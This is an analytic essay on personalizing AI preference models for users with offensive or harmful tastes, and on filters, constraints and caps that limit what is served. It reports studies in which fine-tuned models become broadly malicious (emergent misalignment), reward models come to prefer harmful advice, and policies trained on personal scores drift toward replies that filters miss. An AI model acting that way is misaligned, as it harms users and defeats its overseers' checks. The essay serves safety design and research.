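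Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic replies but were also the worst at recognizing toxic writing. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of the web text, also lowered scores by about 3% on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. Removing the 8% of documents that looked least toxic instead produced the best recognition of toxic writing on every test. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model for each task before testing it, and this did not make up for the difference.

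They caution that the loss in question answering may come from having less text overall. Size can't fully explain the loss, though, because filters for low-quality text also removed more than a tenth of the data and improved the results. Toxic and useful text also overlapped. The classifier rated books as the most toxic source in one collection, and books were also among the sources whose removal hurt question answering most.

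These experiments are old and used small models. More recently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens after developers try to suppress toxic output. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the total. They then applied several standard detoxification methods and scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100.

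| Detoxification method | Filtered text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| A polite-behavior instruction in the prompt | 32 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39 | 38 |
| Training on preference comparisons | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |

Steering finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model generates text. The model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic of the two before treatment and the less toxic after any of the treatments, though fine-tuning on good examples made hardly any difference.

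Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by entanglement. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its closest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A value near 1 means that the network can hardly change one concept without changing another. In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as examples of it became more common. On this account, a model that has seen little abuse represents it in a way that overlaps with an ordinary concept, so suppressing abuse suppresses the ordinary concept too. Similarly, in Ruth's case, a model that can't separate insults from bluntness can't discount insults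 without also discounting bluntness.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the pretraining text, and it rose again beyond that. Strong steering lowered toxicity much further but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On 200 adversarial prompts, the strongly steered model produced harmful output 38.5% of the time with toxic text in its pretraining and 46% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper claims to settle whether developers should filter toxic text from pretraining, but its models are too small to support that conclusion.

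The findings apply only partly to preference data. A 4chan post in pretraining gives a model an example of abuse. A comparison in which a user chose an insult also records that the user wanted abuse from an assistant, and training on it raises the score of insults. So the studies support keeping toxic text at the stage where a model learns to recognize it, but they don't show that rewarding it is safe. They may even weaken the case for keeping offensive comparisons, because a preference model built on a language model with broad pretraining should already recognize insults before it sees any of Ruth's choices.

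The amounts also differ. The best results came with 10% toxic text, whereas PRISM contains about one flagged reply for every nine participants. To teach the model to separate offense more cleanly from its neighbors through preference data, a collector would have to gather many offensive replies on purpose.

### The safety cost of learning harmless tastes

The evidence on preference data itself is less encouraging. Dong and colleagues, who compared eight personalization methods and tested how well each predicts minority tastes, also checked whether learning users' preferences makes a preference model worse at judging replies in general. They started with a model that other researchers had trained for that general task, then trained it further on each of their three datasets. Before and after, they tested it on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which one reply is known to be better. They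 did this for three kinds of model: a single model for all users, a separate model for each user, and a shared model with a user ID placed before the prompt.

The starting model picked the better reply in 92% of the safety pairs and 84% of the reasoning pairs. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for safety and the second for reasoning.

| Training data | One model for all | One model per user | Shared model with user ID |
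|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of Reddit summaries | 87% / 83% | 93% / 84% | 93% / 83% |
| Eight existing preference models as users | 83% / 75% | 88% / 83% | 83% / 75% |
| Simulated users with opposed tastes | 70% / 58% | 82% / 77% | 70% / 54% |

Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and put it at up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests, but their detailed figures suggest a cause other than personalization. The separate models, which are the most personalized, lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Their 20-point loss was on ordinary chat. The single model for everybody, which is not personalized, lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

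The likely cause is contradictory training labels. The third dataset consists of simulated users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, who disagree about practically every pair. A single model trained on all of them predicted their choices correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance. Labels that cancel out teach a model nothing about the users and can still erode what it learned earlier. The model with user IDs did equally badly, apparently because it never learned to use them. The Reddit annotators mostly agreed with one another, and training on their judgements did almost no harm, but their agreement also left little to personalize.

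None of these datasets was built around offensive tastes. The simulated users disagreed about things like how technical an answer should be, yet learning their preferences made the model worse at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. Deleting every offensive comparison from the training data therefore wouldn't fix this problem, and designers have to test for it even when the tastes in the data are innocent.

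The experiment has limits. Two of the three datasets are synthetic, and the underlying model, LLaMA-2, dates from 2023. The test measured only how the preference model ranks pairs of replies. Nobody trained a policy on the damaged models to see whether it behaved worse.

### A thousand harmful choices

Training a reward model on harmful preferences seems to do more damage than training it on harmless ones. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two publicly available reward models, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of replies from a single field, either medicine or personal finance. They marked the harmful reply as the better one in every pair. In one medical pair, a parent describes a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure during a fever. The reply marked as better says there is usually no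 need for emergency care, while the other says a doctor should see the child that day.

They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including law, sport, careers and home repairs. A different language model wrote these pairs, to make sure the reward model hadn't merely learned one writer's style. The original Llama model never scored a harmful reply above a sound one. After the medical training it did so in 88% of pairs, and after the financial training in more than 95%. The medically trained model preferred bad legal advice in 97% of cases, but bad relationship advice in only 55%.

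A control shows that the harmful content matters. Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred. That copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, far less often than the other trained copies but more often than the original model, which never did. They suspect this happened because the politer replies, like the harmful ones, were also vaguer and more reassuring.

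The politeness training also had a less visible effect. It cut the average gap between the model's scores for sound and harmful advice from about 37 points to 3. Puri and Prakash trace this to the final step, in which a reward model turns its internal summary of a reply into a score. In the original model, the summaries of sound and harmful replies pointed about 28 degrees apart. Any narrow training, harmful or not, brought them within about 4 degrees of each other. After that, a relative turn of little more than a degree was enough to make harmful replies score higher, and only the harmful data produced that turn. Ten steps into a 63-step training run, most of the narrowing had already happened, but the model still preferred sound advice.

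A smaller gap matters when a developer trains a policy on the scores. With the usual objective and $\beta$ set to 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the harmful reply over the sound one by $e^{-37}$, so the policy practically never writes the harmful reply. With the politeness-trained scores, the factor is $e^{-3}$, or about one in twenty. A developer could compensate by rescaling the scores, but only after noticing that they had shrunk.

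Standard tests would probably miss all of this. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Dong and colleagues used, the harmfully trained Llama models lost only about 5 points overall and 7 to 11 on safety, and they still scored higher overall than the untouched Qwen model.

The result weakens the case for faithfully representing harmful preferences. Recording a user's real choice of a harmful reply is accurate, but a model trained on such choices went on to predict a preference for harm in subjects the training never mentioned. A man who wants encouragement to stop his heart medication may still want sound advice about his pension, and a model that predicts otherwise misrepresents him, which is what faithful representation is meant to avoid.

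It is uncertain how far this applies to personalized models. All 1,000 pairs expressed the same kind of preference and had no user ID, whereas a real user's harmful choices would be a few among many ordinary ones. The researchers trained only two models, both from the same developer, and ran most experiments once. They didn't train a policy on the corrupted scores. The harmful examples in their data were bad advice in a confident tone, which differs from cruelty or crude humor.

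### From insecure code to bad taste

Puri and Prakash extended a finding about the language models that write replies. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that OpenAI's GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on thousands of coding answers with hidden security flaws. The paper's title became the name for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly.

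In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, which is closer to the way a preference model shapes a policy. They rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in a single field. Its only feedback was a numerical score for each answer, yet it became more malicious in general. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

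To find out why, they broke the network's internal activity down into about two million features and looked for those that had grown stronger. The most influential one responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, it gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, those models became less malicious. Their explanation is that pretraining gives a model many characters to imitate. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, because a villain would give such advice, and the model then takes on the villain's other behavior too.

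*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, adds another reason why models tend to learn the broad lesson. A model can learn to behave badly in only one field, but the paper found that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution. If preference models work the same way, "this user likes harmful replies" is an easier pattern to learn than "this user likes harmful replies about his medication."

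Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data, which is closer to a realistic set of preferences. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature began to rise at 5% bad data, when behavioral tests still detected no misalignment. The researchers note that earlier work corrupted models with much smaller fractions of bad data, so staying below these thresholds isn't necessarily safe. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers from the code-trained model to about 0.1%.

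The user's request also seems to matter. In *Emergent Misalignment*, training on flawed code did not have the broad effect when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. A later version published in *Nature* (Betley and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The second group did as users asked but didn't become broadly malicious. By analogy, it may be less dangerous to train on a comparison in which Ruth asked for a savage review and picked the most savage one than on one in which she liked an insult she hadn't asked for. A designer who keeps such comparisons should at least keep the request with them.

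All of these experiments used content that could hurt somebody. The evidence on whether merely offensive tastes have the same effect comes from informal research posts. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about music, architecture and similar subjects, in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes. Nothing in the data was harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time.

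The effect was much smaller when the answers expressed popular tastes just as strongly. Unpopular tastes still produced it when the assistant explained them at length or stated them mildly, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, showed the same pattern. Woodruff therefore concludes that the tastes' unpopularity causes the effect.

Readers of Woodruff's post reasonably objected that unpopular and evil answers overlap. A model that has learned to say unpopular things might recommend selling fake designer handbags because people disapprove of it. One reader suggested testing opinions that are unpopular but ethical. Another suspected that the model had learned to be provocative, and proposed training it on unpopular tastes that the assistant admits to sheepishly or that the user has asked for. The post reports no such tests.

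*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports an experiment on swearing, which comes closer to offensive taste. A small Llama model wrote short answers about Wikipedia topics, and another model added swear words without changing the facts. The rewriting model and a second one then checked the results, and any answer that either judged unsuitable was discarded, for instance because it was hostile to the reader or demeaned a group. The Llama model was then trained on the roughly 2,000 remaining answers and asked the standard questions.

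The automatic grader rated many answers as misaligned, but it also marked down harmless answers for swearing, even after the author told it to ignore tone. The author read the 75 worst-rated answers by hand and judged 10 to be clearly malicious and two merely selfish. In one malicious answer, the model used a wish to demand help tracking down a woman who had left. Most of the other 63 were rude but harmless, like the talk of someone who swears a lot. The ordinary model produced no malicious answers.

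One person did this work on one small model, and relatives checked a few of the ratings. But it suggests that a model trained on an offensive style also picks up a personality, mostly rude and occasionally nasty. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another post from 2025, reports a similar effect after training on harmless answers that mentioned excrement. This would fit the idea that models generalize from examples that break social norms as well as from harmful ones.

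Both experiments trained the model that writes the replies, in its own voice. A preference model for Ruth records what she likes to read, which doesn't necessarily indicate how an assistant should behave elsewhere. The risk returns when a developer trains a policy on her scores, because the policy learns to be rude to her in its own voice, and some of the rudeness may turn into malice she didn't ask for. A system that only uses her scores to choose among replies from an unchanged policy avoids the risk from that training.

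### Keeping the effect narrow

The evidence on harmful preferences is strong enough to justify excluding them by default. For offensive tastes, the worked example supports keeping the data, but the experiments give reasons for caution, so the details of training matter more than whether to keep the data.

Designers can keep offensive comparisons from changing the parts of the model that all users share. In a method that gives each user a few weights on shared scoring functions, they can freeze the shared functions and let Ruth's insult comparisons adjust only her own weights, so any overgeneralization stays in her profile. They should also leave those comparisons out of the generic term in a mixed loss. Her profile could still overstate what she likes if a shared function tracks cruelty of every kind.

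A second precaution is to penalize side effects directly. Puri and Prakash note that researchers have gotten models to learn only the narrow lesson from harmful training data by penalizing departures from the original model's behavior. A designer could similarly add comparisons about medicine, money and the law to Ruth's training and penalize any change in how the preference model scores them. Puri and Prakash also suggest a penalty that stops the gap between sound and harmful advice from shrinking, but they propose it as a test of whether the shrinking is necessary for the reversal, and they haven't tried it.

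A personalized model can pass every safety test under the generic user and fail under Ruth's ID, so the designer needs to run the tests with her ID, on subjects far from the ones she rated. The designer should report both the average gap in scores and the percentage of correct rankings, because in the politeness experiment the gap collapsed while most rankings stayed correct. Wang and colleagues would also check internal features such as the toxic persona, which changed before behavior did. They advise developers to take particular care that the data used near the end of training is accurate.

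None of these studies trained a personalized preference model on real people's offensive choices, so the size of the effect for someone like Ruth is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by training three versions of a model for the same users: one on all their comparisons, one without the comparisons that contain an offensive reply, and one with the offensive comparisons confined to each user's own weights. They could then measure how well each version predicts the users' harmless choices and how often it ranks dangerous advice above sound advice under each user's ID. If the third version matched the first on harmless choices and the second on dangerous advice, designers would have little reason to delete the offensive comparisons to protect the model's other rankings.

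## Serving replies: refusing a taste that the model knows

Daniel's preference model has correctly learned that his favorite joke for his brother's wedding is about the bride's weight. The policy has drafted that joke along with several others, so something other than his score has to stop it. A designer can filter replies after scoring them, train the policy under a constraint, use a safety score shared by all users, or limit how far Daniel's score can differ from everyone else's. All four methods leave some record of the taste in the system, and each fails in a different way, with the preference model's accuracy contributing to the filter's failures.

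### A filter after scoring

A filter needs a written standard, a classifier or language model that applies the standard to each reply, and a fallback for when no reply passes. It works with any policy, and the designer can change the standard quickly without retraining anything. But every filter misses some replies, and a model that has learned the user's harmful taste ranks those replies first.

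Suppose the policy drafts 16 candidate replies for Daniel and 8 of them are over the limit. The filter never blocks a permitted reply, but it misses each over-limit reply with probability 5%, independently of the others. The system works down Daniel's ranking and sends the first reply that passes. If his score ranks the 8 over-limit replies first, he gets one of them unless the filter catches all 8. The chance that he gets one is

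$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

Suppose instead that his score does not distinguish permitted from over-limit replies, so the system in effect picks at random among the replies that pass the filter. If the filter misses $K$ over-limit replies, then $8+K$ replies pass, and the chance of sending an over-limit one is $K/(8+K)$. This chance averages about 4% over the possible values of $K$. With the same filter, the system sends an over-limit reply about eight times as often when the model has learned the taste.

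| Candidates and filter | Over-limit replies ranked first | Score indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, 8 over the limit, 5% missed | 34% | 4% |
| 4 candidates, 2 over the limit, 5% missed | 10% | 3% |
| 64 candidates, 32 over the limit, 5% missed | 81% | 5% |
| 16 candidates, 8 over the limit, 1% missed | 8% | 1% |
| 16 candidates, 8 over the limit, and a 5% chance of missing all 8 together | 5% | 2.5% |

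Drafting more replies normally improves best-of-N sampling, because the best of 64 tends to beat the best of 4. But here each additional over-limit reply gives the filter another chance to fail. The last row shows that 34% is pessimistic. Over-limit replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so a real filter that misses one probably misses others too, and the true risk is between 5% and 34%.

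Training the policy on Daniel's scores with the filter in place raises the risk again. Replies that the filter catches get no reward, so the policy drifts toward whatever the filter misses. Cai and colleagues warn that personalized models are especially prone to reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring, because each person's score is based on sparse, narrow feedback.

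A designer can reduce the 34% risk to roughly the indifferent figure by leaving the taste out of the ranking. Alternatively, the system can use the taste to decide which replies need a second check. If a reply ranks first for Daniel but would rank near the bottom for a generic user, his taste probably put it there. The second check should be of a different kind, for example a language model that reads the joke and identifies its target. If it also misses 5%, independently of the first, the overall risk falls to 2%.

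### What knowing the taste buys

This risk has to be weighed against the chance of finding Daniel something he likes among the permitted replies. Suppose the filter blocks the jokes about the bride and the groom's stammer, but the policy has also drafted a joke in which Daniel mocks his own dancing. It passes because it humiliates nobody else. If the model's scoring function tracks mockery in general, which seems likelier than tracking only mockery of other people, this joke might get 0.7 for wit and 1.0 for mockery. With Daniel's weight of 0.8 on mockery, his score for it is 1.5, against 1.1 for the absurd joke. A system that ignored his taste would score the dancing joke at 0.7 and send the absurd one.

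The gain is modest, since the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that he would choose the dancing joke over the absurd one 60% of the time. His score for the joke about the stammer is also 1.5. The score therefore can't distinguish the joke that hurts the groom from the one that hurts nobody, so the filter has to.

Letting the model learn a taste but refusing to serve it is usually a good tradeoff when the taste is merely offensive. Ruth, who likes insulting comments on her stories, can still get savage criticism of the stories without personal insults, and an insult that slips through does little harm.

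When a user has a harmful preference, the permitted reply that best matches it is often one that barely stays within the limit. For the woman recovering from an eating disorder who picks praise for skipping meals, it might be a reply that never mentions food but admires her self-control. A system that ranks permitted replies by how much it predicts she will like them will rank that reply first. The designer should therefore leave harmful preferences out of the ranking and use predictions of them only as a warning.

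### A constraint on the policy

The second design changes what the policy writes. A separate model estimates a cost $c(x,y)$, say 1 for a reply over the limit and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes the user's score while holding the average cost down:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

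Here $d$ is the share of over-limit replies that the designer will accept. The designer can enforce this limit with a penalty by training the policy on $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$, with $\lambda$ set high enough to meet the limit.

The method needs a reliable cost model and enough computing power to retrain, but it leaves the filter fewer over-limit drafts to catch. If the policy writes only 1 over-limit reply in 16 instead of 8 in 16, the filter's failure rate falls from 34% to 5%, so the two designs work well together.

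A penalty makes a reply less likely but doesn't forbid it. With no penalty and $\beta$ at 1, Daniel's policy writes the cruel joke about the bride about 4.5 times as often as the absurd joke. A penalty of 3 reverses those odds, and $\lambda$ has to be 8.4 to make the cruel joke a thousand times rarer than the absurd one. Even at 8.4, a user whose score puts the cruel joke 10 points ahead would get it about five times as often as the absurd one, so a fixed penalty protects least against the strongest tastes.

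A second weakness is that the constraint applies to the average across users. Suppose $d$ is 1%, and 1% of users like racist jokes. A policy can satisfy the constraint exactly by giving those users a racist joke every time and giving everyone else none. The designer therefore has to impose the limit for each user separately and check it by sampling replies under many user IDs. Changing the rule later requires retraining.

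### A shared safety score and a cap on the user's part

Cai and colleagues suggested the other two designs, a safety model that all users share and bounds on each personal score, but didn't test them. Their experiments measured how well the method predicts choices and didn't generate replies.

A shared safety score $s(x,y)$ is the same for every user. It is safer to discard every reply whose safety score is below a threshold and rank the rest by Daniel's score than to add the two scores with some weight. A weight that stops a cruel joke for a user whose scores run from 0 to 3 may do nothing for one whose scores run from 0 to 30. The designer can also raise the threshold for a teenager, or for an adult who seems distressed in the current conversation. Some harmful replies will still get through, and their safety scores will cluster just above the threshold.

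A cap works on the model itself. In the method by Cai and colleagues, a new user's weights on the shared functions start from a common point $w_0$ and move after a step or so of training on that user's choices. A designer could bound the movement:

$$|w_{u,k} - w_{0,k}| \le \rho \quad \text{for each function } k$$

Suppose the shared weight on cruelty is −2, Daniel's own choices would move his weight to 0.8, and $\rho$ is 1. The cap stops his weight at −1. The joke about the bride then scores −1.0 for him, below even the pun at 0.6, so it ranks last without any filter.

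A cap on every weight would also limit harmless quirks, so it would be better to cap only cruelty, if the model has a function for it. Cai and colleagues found that two shared functions predicted choices about as well as a larger number did, and two are unlikely to isolate cruelty. A cap also limits only how far a user's weights can be from the crowd's weights, $w_0$, so it gives no protection if most of the raters behind $w_0$ liked cruelty.

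Regularization, the softer version, penalizes moving away from $w_0$ instead of forbidding it. The penalty stays fixed while every new choice adds evidence for moving, so a newcomer's weights stay close to $w_0$, but the weights of someone who has picked a thousand insults reflect almost nothing but those choices. Because the protection weakens as a user picks more harmful replies, a hard cap is a better safety measure.

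### Fitting replies to a user's sensitivity

All these designs apply the same limit to everyone. Some researchers instead adjust the limit to each person, usually by estimating how sensitive that person is to toxic language. *Beyond a Global Norm*, a July 2026 comparison from Delft University of Technology, tested seven ways to do this with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, without retraining it.

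For each PRISM participant, the researchers estimated sensitivity in six categories: general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. They then had the model answer 200 PRISM prompts three times each. The error is the average difference, across the six categories, between the toxicity of the model's reply and the toxicity of the reply the participant had liked best. They also checked whether the improvement was concentrated in the categories each user was most sensitive to or in the same categories for everyone.

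| Method | When it acts | Cut in error | Aimed at the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction and examples placed before the prompt | Before writing | 47.4% | Hardly |
| Steering the network's internal activity | During writing | 34.6% | Yes |
| Penalizing words that a toxicity classifier flags | During writing | 33.6% | Yes |
| Re-ranking several drafts by a simple distance | After writing | 31.2% | Yes |
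| Contrasting an acceptable style with a toxic one | During writing | 28.9% | Hardly |
| Re-ranking by a distance that allows for overlapping categories | After writing | 28.5% | Yes |
| Rewriting the prompt | Before writing | 28.4% | Hardly |

Results for some methods varied by more than 8 points from run to run, so the order of the lower rows means little. The instruction and examples reduced the error most because they made the model more cautious with everyone. The model also scored lowest on a test of general knowledge when given them.

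Generic caution looks good here because most of the replies that PRISM participants preferred were mild. In a bachelor's thesis from the Delft team, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026), the unadjusted model's average error was only 0.0198 on a scale from 0 to 1, and re-ranking eight drafts reduced it to between 0.0142 and 0.0152. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), another bachelor's thesis from the team, reports that the replies a user accepted and rejected typically differed in toxicity by about 0.0098, roughly the size of the random variation between drafts.

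Slanina also tested how much of the gain came from knowing the individual. Giving each participant the profile of another, randomly chosen participant barely changed the average error. The right profile did help on a more sensitive measure, the share of cases in which the reply was more toxic than the user's own favorite in a category they were sensitive to. That share was 41.2% with the right profile and 44.5% with a random one. With the simplest distance, one average profile for everybody produced a slightly lower error than the personal ones.

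On this dataset, knowing the person helped little. That is weak evidence about people with strong offensive tastes, since PRISM recorded almost nothing that would reveal them. It is better evidence that a designer shouldn't conclude that a model has personalized just because its error fell.

Every selector in Slanina's thesis also chose safer text than users wanted. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women. The participant had preferred a reply saying that the justifications often rest on religious or moral beliefs "rather than on evidence or scientific facts". The re-ranker instead chose a vaguer answer with a much lower toxicity score. The preferred reply was frank but not abusive.

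### A profile that cannot record a liking

All seven methods aim to fit the same estimate of sensitivity, and the estimate has a flaw that matters here. Take a user who gave reply $r$ a rating $\rho_r$ from 0 to 100. The researchers convert the rating to a dislike weight $d_r = 1 - \rho_r/100$ and average the toxicity $\tau_c(r)$ of everything the user rated, weighted by dislike:

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_r d_r\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_r}$$

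A high value is supposed to mean that the user repeatedly marked down replies that were toxic in category $c$. Suppose Omar and Lena each rate three replies 90, 50 and 10. They saw the same replies except for their favorites, and Omar's favorite was highly toxic.

| Rating | Dislike weight | Toxicity of Omar's reply | Toxicity of Lena's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
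| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Estimated sensitivity** | | **0.17** | **0.13** |

The sum is $(0.06 + 0.10 + 0.09)/1.5$ for Omar and $(0 + 0.10 + 0.09)/1.5$ for Lena. The formula therefore gives Omar, who loved a toxic reply, a higher sensitivity score than Lena, who never saw one.

This follows from using an average. Each new reply moves the average toward its own toxicity, and the rating determines only how far. A toxic reply therefore raises the estimate at every rating below 100 and has no effect at 100. If Omar had rated the toxic reply 10, his estimate would have been 0.32, so dislike does register, but liking a toxic reply can't lower the estimate.

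The Delft researchers saw part of the problem. *Beyond a Global Norm* cautions that the profiles may reflect exposure to toxic content as much as real sensitivity. Slanina concludes that exposure mostly drives the profiles and behavior has a modest effect. Two weak correlations support that modest effect. Within a single set of replies, people with high sensitivity estimates marked toxic ones down more sharply, and they tended to choose the less toxic alternatives.

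The consequences depend on how a system uses the number. In Slanina's re-ranker, a user at the 10th percentile of estimated sensitivity gets a target at the 90th percentile of toxicity. Lena, who has shown no liking for abuse, would get a more permissive target than Omar. One of Coroi's methods uses the same number in the opposite way, treating users with a high average estimate as tolerant and switching off their protection. That suits Omar, but it would also expose someone who had seen the same toxic reply and hated it.

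Subtracting the average toxicity of all the replies each user saw would correct the example. Omar saw replies averaging 0.30, so his corrected figure is −0.13, which suggests a liking. Lena's is +0.03, a slight dislike. Another of Coroi's methods avoids this problem. It takes the median toxicity of the replies each user accepted and acts only on text above that level. It changed about 13% of replies and cut the error on those by 34%, though that result comes from only 78 prompts.

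Any of these profiles still needs a fixed limit behind it. Slanina points out that a hostile operator could reverse the re-ranker to raise toxicity. To learn whether a user likes abuse, a designer needs a measure that can come out negative, or should ask the user.

### Letting people move the limit

Other researchers let users or businesses choose part of the limit. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats seven categories of content as matters of personal preference: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. It leaves illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content out of personalized training because the researchers want to suppress these for everyone.

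Their dataset has 44,100 pairs of pictures and 1,000 simulated users. For each user they sampled attributes such as age, religion and mental health, and a language model inferred which categories of harmful content that person would ban or allow. Each pair contains a harmful picture and a safe version of the same idea. When the prompt asks for the harmful picture, training marks the safe one as preferred if the user bans that category and the harmful one if the user allows it. When the prompt is harmless, training marks the safe picture as preferred for every user.

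That last rule is a good one, because a user who tolerates gore should not get it after asking for a birthday card. The division between the categories is harder to defend. It treats pictures of self-harm as a matter of taste, although they harm a vulnerable user whether or not that user wants them, and it suppresses political images for everyone. A model's guess based on somebody's mental health is also a poor reason to relax the limit on self-harm pictures. Lei and colleagues report that their system is stricter than fixed safety methods for restrictive profiles and produces better pictures for permissive ones. The users were simulated, so this is weak evidence about what real people would choose.

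The mechanism adds a small component that takes a summary of the user as input and leaves the main image model unchanged. It requires only about 6% more time per picture and 16 kilobytes of storage per user.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train a language model to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what it may and may not write. The operator places the config in the instructions that precede every conversation. In their example, a game company allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. Only authorized people, such as the company's safety experts, may submit a config, and the model's provider reviews it and changes it where necessary. The company's users get the adapted model but cannot change its config, which prevents a malicious user from writing his own.

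People can read and argue about a written rule, which they can't do with a list of weights. It also separates two questions that personalized models tend to merge. The config determines what the system may write, and a preference model can then rank the permitted replies for each person. The review process suits a few hundred businesses but would be hard to run for millions of individuals, so Daniel would have to choose among settings that somebody else had approved.

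Zhang and colleagues measure success by combining helpfulness with compliance. For one config and a set of test prompts, the score is

$$\sum_j h_j f_j$$

where $h_j$ says how helpful reply $j$ is, from 0 to 1, and $f_j$ is +1 if the reply obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal has no helpfulness and counts zero. The final figure averages these sums over all configs. Under this measure, a model that answers nine questions well and then gives working instructions for a poison that the config forbids scores 8, while one that refuses everything scores 0. The trade-off is sensible for severed limbs in a video game and wrong for poison. Limits on grave harms should therefore stay outside the part that anyone can configure.

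Putting such requirements in the prompt does not seem to be enough if the model has had no special training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.281 on one of their tests without added instructions, 0.251 with them, and 0.222 with both instructions and five worked examples. Lei and colleagues likewise found that using a language model to rewrite prompts enforced users' boundaries less strictly than training did. In the Delft comparison, instructions made the model more cautious but did not fit it to the person. A company that describes Daniel's limits in an ordinary model's prompt should not assume that the model will respect them.

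### Partial help and flat refusal

When every candidate is over the limit, the system has to tell the user something. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to different ways of refusing. Their 480 participants each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, and before each exchange they read a motive to adopt. In one pair of motives, the participant was either a humorist collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to reuse against a group.

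The chatbot replied in one of five ways. It could refuse flatly, refuse with an explanation, decline and offer something related, give general information without usable detail, or comply in full. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were assigned to play someone malicious. Their clear second choice was general information without usable detail, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive made almost no difference.

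Because users prefer full compliance, training on their ratings will reward a system for helping with bad requests, so the limit can't come from those ratings. Users also prefer partial help to a flat refusal, which is a reason to build it into the fallback. For the man who wants encouragement to stop his heart medication, a flat refusal ends the conversation. A partial answer could explain why people find these drugs hard to live with, which side effects a doctor can often reduce, and why stopping suddenly is dangerous.

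Current preference models would often steer a system away from partial help. Zheng and colleagues had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o judge the same five kinds of reply. The models often ranked partial help last among the ways of declining. Several put flat refusal first when the motive was malicious, while two ranked full compliance first on openly harmful requests whatever the motive. The nine language models in the study also seldom gave partial help unprompted. A system that picks the highest-scoring draft will therefore rarely send one that gives partial help.

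A designer can get around this by having the policy write several partial answers once the filter has blocked everything else, then using the user's own score to choose among them. The personal model is useful here and poses little risk. It might predict that Ruth wants one blunt sentence and that another user wants the reason.

The study's participants all lived in the United States, each exchange was a single prewritten reply, and people playing a malicious role may not have reacted as a malicious person would. Its partial replies are also deliberately vague and don't disclose that anything was left out, which designers shouldn't copy. Daniel would reasonably feel cheated if he found out. A partial answer that adds "I've left out jokes about the bride" would be more honest, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one, so nobody knows how much of the benefit it would keep.

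If Daniel rates a refusal 5 out of 100 and the next round of training treats this as an ordinary rating, his score for refusals falls, and his scores for the over-limit jokes rise relative to every permitted way of declining. The system should record that a limit decided the reply and keep such ratings out of the data that trains his score.

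## Holding a record of a user's offensive tastes

Even if the serving limits never fail and Daniel never gets a cruel joke from his assistant, the company still holds the comparisons in which he picked one, along with weights that predict he would pick one again. Other people can use that record against him, and filtering the assistant's replies doesn't prevent that.

### Harm without a reply

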